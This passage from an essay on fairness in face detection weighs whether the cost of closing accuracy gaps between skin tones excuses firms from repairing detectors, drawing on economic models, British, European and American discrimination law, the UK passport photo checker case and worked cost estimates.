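| **Disclose:** state accuracy in the instructions | High-risk system in the EU | Maker | EU dates |
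| **Disclose:** have evidence for advertising claims | Claims about accuracy or bias in the US | Whoever makes the claim | In force |
| **Disclose:** prove that there was no discrimination | Complainant in the EU establishes facts that suggest it | Usually the user | In force |
| **Disclose:** provide notices and documentation | Tool materially influences an important decision in Colorado | Makers and users | 1 January 2027, unless delayed |
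| **Correct:** mitigate bias, and repair or withdraw systems that break the rules | High-risk system in the EU | Maker | EU dates |
| **Correct:** carry out a plan to reduce differences within 90 days | Independent test in Washington finds a material unfair difference | Maker | Since July 2021 |
| **Correct:** end an unjustified disadvantage | Indirect discrimination in the EU or UK | Usually the user | In force |
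| **Correct:** no specific duty | Ordinary camera, video-call program or visitor counter | Nobody | – |

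## Whether the cost of a repair excuses a firm from making it

When a firm knows how to close most of an accuracy gap but decides not to, the reason is usually cost. That is a poor excuse if the product is exam software that locks students out, though a better one if it is a photo filter. For products in between, the strength of the excuse depends largely on how often the detector fails the same people and what they can do when it does.

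### Why firms may spend too little

A firm may spend too little on a small group of customers even if nobody there is prejudiced. Elzayn and Fish, in *The Effects of Competition and Regulation on Fairness in Data-Driven Markets*, model a firm that buys training data separately for each group. More data lowers the group's error, which attracts more of its members as customers. The firm stops buying when more data would cost more than it brings in. Without competitors, it ends up with this error for each group, measured above the lowest achievable level:

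error = (q × γ / (μ × β))^(1/(q + 1))

Here μ is the size of the group, β is how strongly errors deter its members, γ reflects the cost of data about them, and q describes how slowly error falls as data grows. Suppose quadrupling the data halves the error, so q is 2, and the firm has ten lighter-skinned customers for every darker-skinned one. If the groups are otherwise alike, the error is 10^(1/3), or about 2.2, times as high for darker-skinned customers. If photographs of them also cost twice as much, it is 20^(1/3), or about 2.7, times as high.

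Competition does not reliably help. When Elzayn and Fish add a second firm, the result depends on how customers choose:

- If some customers are loyal to a brand, the ratio stays at 2.2.
- If each firm's share of a group rises gradually as its error falls relative to its rival's, the ratio grows to √10, or 3.2.
- If all customers go to the firm with the lower error, even when the difference is tiny, group size stops mattering.

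Elzayn and Fish call the last case extremely unrealistic. Camera buyers, for example, seldom know the miss rate for people with their skin tone.

They also compare two rules that a regulator could impose on a firm without competitors. The table shows both rules applied to the ten-to-one example, with the larger group's error set at 1% before regulation.

| Rule | Error, larger group | Error, smaller group |
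|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Equal error for both groups | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| No group above 1.5% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

The equal-error rule makes the larger group worse off because the firm can no longer improve that group's results without also buying data for the smaller group. In the model, a limit on each group's error never has that effect, although a very strict limit could make the product unprofitable. This is another reason to limit the worst group's miss rate as well as the gap between groups.

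Elzayn and Fish's model fits a phone camera better than an airport kiosk. They assume that firms and users both benefit from better accuracy, but acknowledge that this is not true of many important uses, including face recognition. Travellers do not choose their kiosk, so its maker may lose nothing when the kiosk fails to detect their faces, unless the airport complains. They also assume that better accuracy requires more data. In the kiosk trial, a free detector found every face that the old one had missed, so the lack of a proper test was probably a bigger problem than the price of data.

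Where a repair does require data, a rule that demands balanced datasets can leave the under-represented group with less data than before. Chaintreau, Maio and Ziani (2025), in *The Cost of Balanced Training-Data Production in an Online Data Market*, model a marketplace that accepts only datasets with a fixed share of each group. Suppose a seller would earn $50,000 from photographs of lighter-skinned people and lose $80,000 on photographs of darker-skinned people. If required to supply both, the seller would lose $30,000, and so would supply neither. Chaintreau and colleagues prove that any required mix can shut down some market in this way.

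The rule is less likely to shut the market down as the market grows. If the first set of photographs later earns $10 million and the loss on the second rises to $800,000, the rule costs the seller only 8% of its profit. In the model, that share shrinks towards zero as the market grows, although the cost in dollars can keep rising. If sellers already produce some data about every group, a rule requiring equal shares never shuts the market down, but rules requiring other mixes still can.

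Chaintreau and colleagues assume that data about one group never helps with another, so they probably overstate the cost for face detectors, which learn a lot about one group's faces from those of other groups. Even so, cost is a more convincing excuse for a start-up that needs thousands of new photographs than for a large phone maker.

### How British and European courts weigh cost

When a neutral practice puts an ethnic group at a disadvantage, British courts ask whether it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. EU law requires the means to be appropriate and necessary. A university that uses face detection in online exams has a legitimate aim, preventing cheating. It would also have to show that the software helps prevent cheating and that a less harmful method would not work about as well.

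Saving money does not by itself excuse a firm from making a repair. The leading British cases concern age discrimination at work, but the test is worded the same way for race. In *Woodcock v Cumbria Primary Care Trust* (2012), a health service chief executive had lost his post in a reorganisation. Young (2012) explains in *Can saving cost be a 'legitimate aim'?* that the Trust gave him 12 months' notice shortly before his 49th birthday. According to Personnel Today, it skipped its normal consultation so that he would leave before he turned 50 and qualified for enhanced early-retirement benefits.

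The Trust still won, and *Woodcock v Cumbria Primary Care Trust* on agediscrimination.info explains that the Court of Appeal described the Trust's aim broadly, as carrying out a genuine redundancy exercise at no extra cost. An employer therefore needs some aim besides saving money, which lawyers call the "costs plus" rule.

The same court applied the rule in *Heskett v Secretary of State for Justice* (2020). After budget cuts, the employer had slowed pay rises, which hit younger staff hardest. Curtis's *Cost plus* (2020) reports that Heskett would have needed 23 years to reach the top of his pay band instead of eight or nine. Global Compliance News' *Employer's need to balance the budget does not breach the cost-plus rule* (2021) quotes the court's principle that saving costs "will not, without more, amount to the achieving of a legitimate aim". But the judges accepted that an employer may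 need to live within its means. It also helped the employer that the policy was temporary and managers were already considering how to make it less discriminatory.

The difference between the two is small. agediscrimination.info's *Heskett v Secretary of State for Justice* (2020) gives the example of an employer who unlawfully pays part-time staff less per hour simply because it is cheaper. An employer who describes the same saving as balancing the books may have a defence. Thompsons Solicitors' *Woodcock v Cumbria Primary Care Trust* reports that the lower appeal tribunal in that case criticised the rule for encouraging "artificial game-playing". The tribunal would have let cost alone justify a practice if its discriminatory effect was minor and very expensive to avoid.

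Solicitors Journal's *Justifying age discrimination on grounds of cost* cites *Hill*, in which the European Court of Justice held that employers cannot justify discrimination solely by arguing that avoiding it would cost more. In *Roks*, the court held that a member state cannot use its budget to justify a discriminatory social policy.

A university that kept a faulty detector could therefore say that it wanted secure exams within a fixed budget. That might be a legitimate aim, but the university would still have to show that the detector was a proportionate way to achieve it. That would be hard if the supplier offered a better detector at the same price, or if staff could easily have supervised the affected students. A plan to replace the software by a set date would strengthen the university's case.

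### American law and the search for alternatives

Under the US Civil Rights Act, if workers show that an employer's practice has a disparate impact on a racial group, the employer must prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the workers can win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would meet its needs with less harm. In *Watson v Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), four Supreme Court justices wrote that the cost of an alternative is relevant to whether it would be as effective as the challenged practice.

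Suppose an employer's video-interview software uses an old Haar cascade that often fails to detect darker-skinned applicants' faces. A small, free neural network that detects more of them would be a strong candidate for a less discriminatory alternative, while a larger network that required new computers in every office would be a weaker one.

Rejected applicants can rarely identify such an alternative, because they can't retrain the software or test it on hundreds of people. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Black, Koepke and colleagues therefore argue that firms covered by civil rights law should have a duty to make a reasonable search for one. Their main reason is that developers can often train many models that are equally accurate overall but make different mistakes. Amazon's experiment with a small face detector fits this argument because reweighting the training data narrowed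 the gap between skin tones without lowering average recall.

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas examine the limits of such a search in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2025), which is largely compatible with the 2024 paper that Barocas also co-wrote. A model that looks less discriminatory on the data a firm used to choose it may not be less discriminatory for new people, so they argue that a purely numerical definition will not work and that the law needs a standard of reasonableness. They also identify mathematical and computational obstacles to an efficient search, but consider these fairly weak.

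Choosing a detector by its past results can make it look fairer than it is. Suppose a firm trains ten versions, each of which would miss 2% of lighter-skinned people and 5% of darker-skinned people in the long run. It tests each version on a different set of 300 people from each group. By chance alone, the version with the smallest measured gap will typically show a gap of less than 1 point, although its true gap is 3 points. A duty to search would therefore have to include a second test of the chosen version on new people, which may cost more than training the ten versions.

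### What a firm owes the people its detector misses

Inioluwa Deborah Raji, one of the researchers who re-audited the gender classifiers in 2019, said in the BBC's *UK passport photo checker shows bias against dark-skinned women* (2020) that if a system "doesn't work for everyone, it doesn't work". A good argument supports this strict view. Few firms would release a camera that failed one buyer in twelve. A firm whose camera fails one in twelve of its darker-skinned buyers has charged them the same price for a worse product, and has treated other people as the normal customer.

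Taken literally, though, this standard would keep every face detector off the market. All of them miss some people, and they may miss people who are old, tall or wearing glasses as well as people with dark skin. A firm needs some way to decide when the product works well enough.

One answer is to set a minimum level of accuracy for each group. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1987 that it matters morally whether people have enough, not whether they have the same amount. On that view, a detector that misses 0.1% of faces in one group and 0.3% in another may be acceptable.

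But what counts as enough can depend on what other people get. If a border gate misses 2% of travellers of every race, a traveller sent to the staffed desk will probably think little of it. If it misses 2% of Black travellers and 0.1% of white travellers, and equal numbers of each use it, about 95% of the people at the desk will be Black. They may reasonably conclude that nobody tested the gate on people like them. A firm whose product is used in public therefore has a reason to limit the gap in accuracy between groups, even after every group has reached the minimum.

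Some writers reject equality between groups as a goal, but their main objection has little force against repairing a face detector. Poe and El Mestari (2023), in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that equal outcomes conflict with accuracy wherever groups really differ. If 10% of one group and 20% of another will fail to repay a loan, an accurate forecast has to predict more defaults in the second group. But everyone who stands in front of a kiosk has a face, so a perfect detector would find 100% of both groups. For inaccurate results, Poe and El Mestari themselves recommend a more representative sample or a more robust model, and either could be the repair a detector needs.

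On a common-sense view of how much a firm should spend, its duty grows with the harm that a miss causes and shrinks with the cost of preventing it. The same money might do more good elsewhere, for example by fixing a fault that endangers people. A minimum standard protects small groups, which this reasoning would put at a disadvantage. A new detector costs the same to develop whether it helps 200,000 people or 2,000, so without such a standard the smallest groups would always have the weakest claim to a repair, even though each of their members suffers just as much.

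Postponing a release can also harm the people the repair is meant to help. Suppose that a kiosk saves five minutes for every traveller it detects and delays every traveller it misses by ten minutes. With an 8% miss rate, darker-skinned travellers still save an average of 0.92 × 5 − 0.08 × 10 = 3.8 minutes, so postponing the release would make them worse off as a group. But the 8% lose time, and a detector tends to miss the same people on each trip. The argument for releasing first is also weaker when the repair is quick. It might excuse releasing a product a year before new training data is ready, but not skipping a free replacement that takes three weeks to install. The argument also gives no reason to leave the fault in place once the product is on sale.

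Another objection is that better detection of Black faces could make it easier to watch Black people. If police mainly point cameras at Black neighbourhoods, a detector that finds more faces there may expose more residents to surveillance and false matches. This is a serious reason not to build or sell such a system, but a poor reason to leave a fault in a passport gate or a phone, where the person wants the camera to work. Nor does a faulty detector reliably protect people from surveillance, because it will still find most of them. A firm that sells one detector for many purposes can improve it and refuse to license it for crowd surveillance.

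Firms sometimes reply that the fault is not theirs. The maintainers of a software library keep an old detector because many programs use it, a kiosk maker chooses it because it is free, and an airport buys the kiosk because its average results look good. Each decision seems reasonable, yet darker-skinned travellers end up at the staffed desk. Lin and Chen (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, call this kind of harm structural injustice, a term from the philosopher Iris Marion Young. Their examples come from medicine. In the United States, research on cystic fibrosis, which mostly affects white people, gets 3.4 times as much funding per patient as research on sickle cell anaemia, which is about as severe and mostly affects Black people.

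Lin and Chen conclude that everyone who takes part in such a system shares responsibility for changing it. Each participant may then wait for the others to act. In the kiosk example, the maker can best act because it can test the whole product and replace the detector. The airport can refuse to buy a kiosk without test results for each group.

### The British passport photo checker

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, released a product with a known problem of this kind. Since 2016, people applying for a passport online have uploaded a photograph to an automated checker, which warns them if the photograph seems to break the rules, for example because their mouth is open. The BBC's *Passport facial recognition checks fail to work with dark skin* calls the technology face recognition, but the checker judges a photograph's quality and does not need to identify the person in it.

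The campaigner Sam Smith obtained the Home Office's explanation through a freedom of information request, which New Scientist reported in 2019. Bailiwick Express' *Home Office admits it knew passport photo checker had issues* quotes the explanation. In user research with many ethnic groups, people with very light or very dark skin "found it difficult to provide an acceptable ...". The ministry said that "overall performance was judged sufficient to deploy" nevertheless.

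The quoted reply is narrower than some of the headlines. It doesn't give the number of people who had difficulty or identify whether the software, the camera or the lighting caused it, and it mentions very light skin as well as very dark. It does show that the ministry knew about the problem and relied on overall performance, which can look good even when results for a small group are poor. It doesn't mention the cost of a repair.

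In 2020, the BBC ran 1,130 photographs of politicians through the checker. All the photos met the official standards, so every warning was a mistake.

| Group | Wrongly flagged as poor quality |
|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 22% |
| Darker-skinned men | 15% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 14% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 9% |

If the four groups were about equal in size, each gap between skin tones is uncertain by five or six points either way. Sex mattered about as much as skin tone, so repairing the checker only for darker skin would have left lighter-skinned women with a high error rate. The checker's warnings also suggest more than one fault. Elaine Owusu, a Black student, uploaded five photographs and was warned each time that her mouth looked open, which suggests the checker had trouble with the shape of her lips. Warnings about reflections, or about a face that blended into the background,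 are more likely to involve skin tone and lighting.

Applicants could override the warning. According to the Home Office's *Passports* (2024), a member of staff then decides whether the photograph is suitable. This makes a wrong warning far less serious than a refused passport. But Futurism reported that people who overrode the checker saw further warnings, which could have led some to pay for a new photograph instead. Cat Hallam, another user, told the BBC that she had tried ten photographs over a week.

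Given this fallback and the millions of people who found the service useful, the Home Office could defend releasing its checker in 2016 if no better one was available. Its later conduct is much harder to defend. The passport office said in February 2020 that its supplier had dealt with the problem in an update. In March 2021 the office confirmed that it had still not installed the update, according to Biometric Update's *UK still to apply updates to 'biased' biometric passport scanning software*. The BBC's 2020 test must therefore have measured the old version.

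By then, the supplier had already developed the repair, so the main remaining cost was testing and installing it. Home Office's *Passports* (2025) reports about seven million online applicants a year. Suppose 4% of them, or 280,000, have dark skin, and the gap in error rates was 7 points. The checker would then have given them about 20,000 more wrong warnings a year than with equal error rates. If the update removed that gap and cost £200,000 to test and install, it would cost £10 for each wrong warning avoided, counting only the first year. The cost probably doesn't explain the delay, though the pandemic may explain part of it.

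The Home Office has since said that its supplier's algorithm was tested extensively. It was asked in 2024 whether it would review the algorithm for ethnic diversity, and replied that it would keep developing the checker as the technology improved. Its answer included no error rates by skin tone, so the public can't tell whether the gap has closed.

The Home Office has also been slow to update face recognition software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the supplier's false match rate for its worst-served group, West African women aged 65 and over, fell from 1.9% in the 2018 version to 0.5% in the 2024 version. A buyer can miss such improvements if nobody is responsible for installing updates.

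### A repair that costs $600,000

Suppose that a product has 200,000 darker-skinned users and that its detector misses 8% of them, compared with 0.5% of lighter-skinned users. Each time all the darker-skinned users try it once, 15,000 more of them fail than would fail with equal miss rates:

- extra failures: 200,000 × 7.5% = 15,000
- cost of the repair per failure avoided: $600,000 / 15,000 = $40

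The $40 figure holds only if the repair closes the whole gap. If the repair lowered the miss rate only to 2%, it would prevent 12,000 failures, at $50 each. More importantly, the $40 figure counts only one use per person, and most people use a product more than once. The table shows three products over their whole lives, with invented but plausible losses.

| Product | Uses per person | Extra failures | Loss per failure | Total loss |
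|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo filter | 50 | 750,000 | $0.10 | $75,000 |
| Border gate | 20 | 300,000 | $5 | $1.5 million |
| Online exam | 4 | 60,000 | $60 | $3.6 million |

The loss at the border gate is 15 minutes of a traveller's time, valued at $20 an hour. The exam figure is based on the assumption that one failure in 50 makes a student miss the exam, at a cost of $3,000 in fees and lost time. For the exam and the gate, the repair is clearly worth $600,000. For the filter, it costs eight times as much as the harm it prevents, so the money would do more good elsewhere. But if people used the filter 500 times each, the total loss would be $750,000, and the repair would be worthwhile.

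The calculation leaves out the insult of a product that works for a person's friends but not for them, and the anxiety of a student who fears that the camera will lock her out again. It also counts 300,000 failures the same whether they are spread over many travellers or concentrated on a few. Detectors tend to miss the same people repeatedly, so the real distribution is closer to the concentrated one, which most people would consider less fair.

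If the border gate had 20,000 darker-skinned users instead of 200,000, the loss would be $150,000, and a firm that compared only total costs and benefits would not make the $600,000 repair. Yet each affected traveller would be as badly off as before. If the gate has 2 million users in all, the repair costs 30 cents per user. A firm that can spread the cost that widely can hardly say it can't afford to bring every group up to a minimum standard.

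The organisation that pays for the repair may not be the one that benefits. If each missed traveller takes five minutes of an officer's time at $40 an hour, 15,000 extra failures cost the border agency $50,000. With four trips per traveller each year, that comes to $200,000 a year, so the $600,000 repair would pay for itself in three years. But the gate's maker would pay for the repair, and the agency would get the savings. The agency can solve this by setting a maximum miss rate for each group in the contract, so that bidders include the cost of meeting it in their price.

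### When a fallback, warning or limited release is enough

A good fallback can make it acceptable to release a product before its repair is ready. In an exam, a member of staff could admit the student within a minute, without asking her to prove that the software failed, and add the lost time to the end. A telephone line with a half-hour wait would not be enough. The firm should test the fallback on the people who will need it and count how many give up before reaching it.

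A fallback is weaker as a permanent solution. If a border gate has a quick staffed desk beside it, travellers whose faces the gate misses may lose only a few minutes, but darker-skinned people would still be 16 times as likely to need the desk. If the agency later cut the desk's staff because most travellers used the gate, those people would wait longer.

A warning helps only people who can act on it. A shopper can choose another doorbell if the box lists the camera's miss rates by skin tone and its poor performance in dim light. Students can't choose their exam software, and travellers can't choose the system used at a border, so the firm should give this information to the university or border agency before signing a contract. Telling darker-skinned users to buy a brighter lamp would shift the cost of the fault onto them.

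A limited release should restrict where people use the product, not who uses it. If the gap is 1 point under a good lamp and 7 points beside a window, the firm can sell the kiosk only to customers who install the lamp. It can also make the software optional and keep the old method available. For a photo filter, either measure might be enough indefinitely. For an exam or a border gate, the firm should also set a deadline for the repair and agree to withdraw the detector if it misses it. The Home Office had promised to keep refining its checker but set no deadline, and the finished update sat unused for about a year.
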